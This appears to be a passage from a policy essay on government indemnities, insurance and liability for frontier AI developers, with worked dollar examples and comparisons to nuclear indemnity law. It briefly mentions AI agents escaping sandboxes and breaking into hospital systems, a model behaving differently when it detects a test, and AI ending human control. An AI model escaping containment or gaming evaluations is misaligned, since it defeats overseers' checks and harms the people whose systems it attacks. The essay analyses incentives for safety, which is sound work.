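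Suppose that better monitoring would cut the yearly chance of this accident from 2% to 1%. The monitoring would save society $50 million a year in expected harm. It would save the developer $45 million a year without an indemnity, $4.95 million with the 10% share and $500,000 under the standard clause. If the monitoring cost $4 million a year, the developer would buy it without an indemnity or with the 10% share, but not under the standard clause. If it cost $20 million, only a developer without an indemnity would buy it.

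Suppose the accident happened partly because the chief executive, knowing that the agent was dangerous, ordered staff to switch off its monitoring to meet a deadline. The table shows what the developer would pay if its insurers still paid their $500 million. The last column adds a $200 million fine that nobody reimburses.

| Terms | Ordinary carelessness | Willful misconduct by the chief executive | Willful misconduct and a fine |
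|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Standard clause | $50 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| 10% share, with the standard misconduct rule | $495 million | $495 million | $695 million |
| 10% share, with no cover for willful misconduct | $495 million | $4.5 billion | $4.7 billion |

The standard clause would remove coverage for the developer's own property and for the government's claims, but outsiders suffer all the losses here, so the chief executive's order doesn't increase what the company pays. Only the terms in the last row make the company pay more for the misconduct. Under those terms, victims must collect from the developer unless the government pays them first and then seeks repayment.

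The insurers might refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing. Without an indemnity, the developer's bill would then rise to $5 billion. Under the standard indemnity clause, the developer and the government could argue over who owes the $500 million that the insurers did not pay. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government covers what insurance does not pay, but its share does not grow if the contractor's coverage is "reduced." A court would have to decide whether an insurer's refusal counts as a reduction.

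A $200 million fine matters most to a developer that has an indemnity. Under the standard clause, it would raise the developer's bill from $50 million to $250 million, whereas without an indemnity it would add only about 4%. The fine is still far smaller than the $4.45 billion that the clause spares the developer. California can impose at most $1 million for one violation of its frontier AI law, which would raise the bill under the clause from $50 million to only $51 million.

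### What the largest developers could pay

An indemnity weakens deterrence more for a company that could have paid for an accident than for one that could not. In 2026 the largest AI developers probably became able to pay for an accident of this size. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic ended its first day of public trading, November 19, with a market value of about $1.75 trillion. A $4.5 billion bill would be about a quarter of 1% of that.

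However, market value is the price investors will pay for all of a company's shares, not money the company holds. For an AI developer, it mostly reflects profits that investors expect in the future. If the company harms someone, a court cannot order the investors to hand over their shares, because the shares belong to them. It can order the company to pay from what it owns, such as cash, investments and equipment, but not from a data center it rents.

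Real payments so far have been much smaller than these valuations. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet, according to CSIS, and was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. OpenAI's reported insurance limit of about $300 million would cover 6% of a $5 billion loss.

A valuable company can raise cash by selling new shares. To raise $100 billion, a company worth $1.75 trillion would have to sell shares equal to about 6% of its value, or about 11% if the accident had already halved its share price. But investors might not buy if they expected more lawsuits or if the government had ordered the company to withdraw its main model, so the money could be hardest to raise when victims needed it.

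The company's market value still matters for deterrence. Shareholders can lose all of it if the company fails, so they have a reason to want safety even if the company has little cash. But managers may worry more about falling behind a competitor, and the share price can recover after a disaster that permanently harms its victims.

The usual argument for an indemnity is that one accident could ruin the contractor. This argument is weak for a $5 billion accident at one of the largest developers. It is much stronger for a startup with $100 million, which would ignore nearly all of that loss even without an indemnity because it couldn't pay it. An agency could reasonably make the largest developers bear the first $10 billion or more of any loss and give smaller ones more cover. Giving everyone the same terms would remove the most deterrence from the largest developers, where liability now works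 best.

### Naming the risk

To indemnify an AI company, the Pentagon would have to define the risk in the contract. FAR's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions* limits the underlying power to agencies with functions connected to national defense, so it would fit a targeting system more easily than a chatbot for a benefits office. The main statutes do not define what is unusually hazardous, so they do not rule out an AI risk.

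A definition such as "any harm caused by an AI model" would include billing errors and bad advice, which a company can often prevent or insure. A definition limited to break-ins by AI agents would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it would exclude cases where a model helped a terrorist make a pathogen.

Some proposals define the risk by its results instead. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, treats harm as catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or if it significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The bill counts harm from a single event or over any 12 months.

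The 12-month rule makes sense in a bill that imposes liability, because it catches a company that causes many smaller accidents. It would work badly in an indemnity, because a developer that had already caused $990 million of damage in one year would know that the government would start paying after the next $10 million, and would have less reason to be careful for the rest of the year. An indemnity should therefore count each accident separately.

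Whatever the definition, somebody has to decide whether an accident meets it. CSIS cites the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 as a warning. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of claims. CSIS recommends that Congress name in advance an official to certify whether an AI catastrophe has occurred.

### Putting a price on it

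A fee that fell when a developer took better precautions could preserve the developer's incentive to be careful, but someone would have to estimate the risk, which insurers find hard. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable. Insurers don't know how large the worst loss could be or how often losses will happen, and they can't see how their customers use the models. AI-specific policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so the largest would cover 1% of a $5 billion accident.

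The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialized market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Both could be right about different losses. AI errors such as invented facts and mistaken invoices are common enough to give insurers data fairly soon, but insurers might not have data on catastrophic losses until after a catastrophe has happened.

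Trout's compulsory indemnity is meant for those catastrophes. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, set by a yearly survey of experts. The survey would encourage honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts what the others will say. Suppose 40% of the experts say a certain disaster has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance, but the experts predicted, on average, that only 20% would say so. Because that answer is more common than predicted, everyone who gave it earns a bonus. In theory, experts expect to earn the most by being honest, as long as they believe that most of the others are honest too.

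An advantage of the proposal is that a developer could reveal how dangerous its work is without revealing how the model works. It would also make the developer pay before an accident, when it still has the money. Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, adding more public money to projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. A project would receive $16 million in total if four developers each gave $1 million, but only $4 million if one developer gave the whole $4 million.

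The main weakness is that the survey rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If all the experts overlook the same danger, they can answer honestly and still set the fee far too low, and there may be no accidents to reveal the mistake. The fee might not reward care either. Trout recommends basing it on the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency, and his sample question is about how likely a disaster is for a given amount of computing. A careful developer and a careless one that used the same amount could then pay the same fee, which is almost exactly Trout's criticism of the old nuclear fees. To avoid this, the survey would need separate questions about each developer, and outside experts would need to know what each one does about safety.

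Independent inspections could supply some of that knowledge. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance startup that employs Trout, insures customers only if they meet its safety standard, and outside evaluators check them every quarter. CSIS wants governments to license organizations to do such checks more widely. The idea came from Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS paper. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, as banks chose their credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A government that indemnified a developer could avoid this by choosing the inspector itself.

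### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Several proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act. In *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Henson (2025) argues that AI, like early nuclear power, is useful, unpredictable and hard to insure. She proposes government-backed insurance, with its own pricing model and oversight, in areas including health care and self-driving cars. This could help victims who would get nothing from private insurers. But cars crash often, and carmakers and hospitals already buy liability insurance. Government coverage of their ordinary accidents might replace a market that could have rewarded safer companies.

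The CSIS plan would leave the government less exposed to ordinary losses. Private insurance would pay first, the AI industry next, and the federal government only for what remains. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by insurers, AI companies and researchers that suggested about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. Congress would prepare the plan now but wait for better data on accidents before setting its terms.

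The industry layer could deter carelessness better than the nuclear pool, in which the owner of a failed reactor pays only about 1% of the damage. If five AI developers equally shared the cost of a $20 billion accident after $500 million of insurance, each would pay $3.9 billion, or nearly 20%. That is far more than a $50 million deductible, though still too little to give a developer reason to take every worthwhile precaution. Each developer would also have a strong reason to monitor the others, because it would share the cost of their accidents.

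Frontier AI developers may not be able to police each other as nuclear operators do. Trout notes that nuclear operators belong to an institute that inspects plants, shares safety lessons, and once helped get a power company's chief executive removed. Frontier developers compete directly and guard their methods, so they are less likely to let a rival inspect their training. They might also use the shared pool to argue for keeping new competitors out.

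The promise of a government backstop can make a company less careful even if the government never pays. CSIS is therefore too optimistic when it says that, if private insurance works well, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. The risk is smaller if developers must lose tens of billions of dollars before the government pays, but it does not disappear for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

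Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws different lessons from nuclear power. He would make the developer alone liable for an AI catastrophe, whether or not it was negligent, up to a legal cap, and require it to insure against this liability. He argues that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and that having to pay for insurance would make them consider a cost they would otherwise ignore.

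Trout argues that a cap on liability need not invite carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If the cap were well above that limit and the company had to insure the difference, more money would be at stake than before. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

That answer was stronger in 2024 than it is now. A $200 billion cap might protect a company worth $1.75 trillion from damages it could have raised the money to pay. The insurance is also largely missing, since $300 million of cover is only 0.15% of $200 billion. If only the developer is liable, a customer that uses a model recklessly owes nothing for a resulting catastrophe. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent accidents more cheaply than their customers can, especially as models become more independent. This seems right for most business customers, but less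 so for a military that writes its own instructions and controls how it uses the model.

Physical differences between the technologies also weaken the comparison. A reactor owner wants to avoid a meltdown partly to save its own plant, but OpenAI still had its models after the Hugging Face breach. A reactor stays in one place, so an insurer can roughly estimate how many people live nearby. A flaw in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, and the developer may replace the model before an insurer finishes studying it.

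Finally, federal regulators licensed commercial reactors and could shut them down. Without a comparable regulator, an AI indemnity modeled on Price-Anderson would lack much of what kept the plants safe.

### Strict liability and forced indemnities

The Future of Life Institute's bill is meant to make developers pay for harm more often. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. A developer would be liable if its model caused such harm, even if the developer had been careful, and could not argue as a defense that the model had acted on its own.

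The case for this is that victims can rarely see what happened inside an AI company, so they may be unable to prove negligence. Current law probably won't help them much. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. Victims would then have to show that the developer tested or monitored its model badly, though nobody agrees on what good testing is.

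The strongest objection to the bill is that making developers liable does not give them the money to pay damages. A startup with $100 million has little more to lose under strict liability than under negligence, and the bill's main provisions do not require insurance. Strict liability could even weaken a poorly funded developer's incentive to take proper care, because doing so would no longer protect it from liability.

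The bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. This addresses an imbalance between developers and their customers. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to 12 months of that customer's fees. A small company that paid $10,000 a year could recover no more than $10,000 from OpenAI, however much harm the model caused it. If the contract also made the company cover claims against OpenAI, the company would be liable for a model it could not inspect or repair.

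It is unclear whether this ban would apply to a government indemnity. An agency that agreed to an indemnity in order to secure a supplier was arguably not forced into it. If a state passed the bill, the ban probably could not override an indemnity that federal law authorizes.

Strict liability combined with the standard indemnity would mostly cost taxpayers. Suppose the victims of the $5 billion accident would have an even chance of winning under a negligence rule and would certainly win under strict liability. Switching to strict liability would raise the government's expected payment after the accident from about $2.2 billion to $4.45 billion, and the developer's from $25 million to $50 million. Victims would be better off, but the developer would have hardly any more reason to be careful. Lawmakers who want strict liability to deter AI companies would also have to limit what the government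 can pay on the companies' behalf.

### One model for soldiers and everyone else

An AI developer often sells the same model to the military and the public, so taking less care in one market can affect the other. By contrast, a missile contractor's carelessness with a missile need not make its other products more dangerous.

How much an indemnity weakens deterrence depends on where the developer's liability comes from. Suppose a safeguard built into a shared model would prevent $80 million of expected harm a year among ordinary customers and $20 million in military use. If the developer would have to pay for all of that harm without an indemnity, the safeguard is worth $100 million a year to it. If the government fully indemnifies the military use, the safeguard is worth $80 million. The developer would still buy it for its ordinary customers if it cost $70 million a year, and soldiers would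 benefit too. But the developer would not buy it at $90 million, and the public would lose $80 million of protection a year because of the military indemnity.

If the military use carried most of the risk, the effect would be much larger. With the two figures reversed, the indemnity would cut the value of the safeguard from $100 million to $20 million. If the developer built a separate model for the military, the indemnity would not affect the public, but liability to ordinary customers would also give the developer no reason to make the military model safe.

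The same overlap makes it hard to tell which accidents arise from work under the contract. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, before release. A developer that planned to sell the tested model to both the Army and the public could argue that the test was part of its Army work, and so be indemnified for a risk it would have taken anyway. The contract should therefore list the tests and model versions it covers, because otherwise an indemnity for one customer's work could extend to much of the developer's business.

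### When the government changes the safeguards

Military customers may want a model to refuse fewer requests than the public version does. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) predicts that legal responsibility for a model's actions will stay with the organizations that develop, deploy or control it. If a company trains a model and the Pentagon has a filter removed from it, both the company and the Pentagon could be among those organizations.

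An indemnity makes the most sense for the part of the risk that the government adds. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing the $5 billion accident with its filter on, and a 3% chance with it off. Turning off the filter raises the expected harm from $50 million a year to $150 million. If the government agreed to pay two-thirds of any loss that occurred with the filter off, the developer's expected cost would stay at $50 million a year. The developer would have the same reason as before to take its other precautions, and the Pentagon would have to consider the cost of its own decision. The developer should get this protection only if it had warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

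Nobody knows such probabilities exactly, but investigators may be able to estimate them better for an AI model than for an explosion. If the developer has kept good records, they could run the model many times in a copy of the same situation, with and without the filter. If the model did the damage in 30 of 1,000 runs without the filter and 10 of 1,000 with it, that would support a two-thirds share for the government. The copy would have to be realistic, and the model might behave differently if it detected the test.

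The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer strictly liable for all the catastrophic harm its model caused and would exempt ordinary deployers. A developer might then have to pay victims in full even if the Pentagon had insisted on removing the filter. In that case, a partial indemnity would serve the purpose of liability by putting the cost on the party that chose the extra risk.

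### Losses that nobody can pay

Some researchers worry that AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. No indemnity could cover such a loss. Trout notes that governments would be judgment-proof too, and there might be no victims left to compensate or courts to hear their claims.

An indemnity also removes almost no deterrence against extinction, because the developer would never have had to pay damages for it. Its owners and staff have a personal reason to avoid a disaster that would kill them, but their lives are a tiny part of the harm. An indemnity can indirectly increase the danger, however. If it makes a developer less careful about agents that escape from sandboxes and break into hospital computer systems, the developer may also neglect the monitoring that would catch something worse.

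Weil has proposed making developers pay extra for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Suppose an AI agent does $50 million of damage to a power company, and a court decides that one in 10,000 such incidents would lead to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The court could add $1 billion in punitive damages. This would give the developer a reason to prevent the catastrophe, because it would be charged for the risk while it could still pay. An indemnity that covered punitive damages would remove that reason by making taxpayers pay the $1 billion.

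Trout doubts that the plan would work, because courts have never used punitive damages this way, judges and juries would have to guess at the odds, and developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their models safer. The fee he proposes would not depend on a smaller accident happening first, because developers would pay it before training a model. He acknowledges that it works much like a tax on danger.

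But the fee would vary greatly with the experts' guesses. If society valued the loss at $1,000 trillion and the experts thought a training run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it, the fee would be $10 billion. If they thought the chance was 1 in a million, it would be $1 billion. A developer that could afford either fee could go ahead, and if the experts had been too optimistic, nobody could collect the difference afterward. A regulator could instead refuse to allow the training run until the developer had shown that its safeguards worked. The regulator would then not need to know the right price, though it would still have to judge the evidence.
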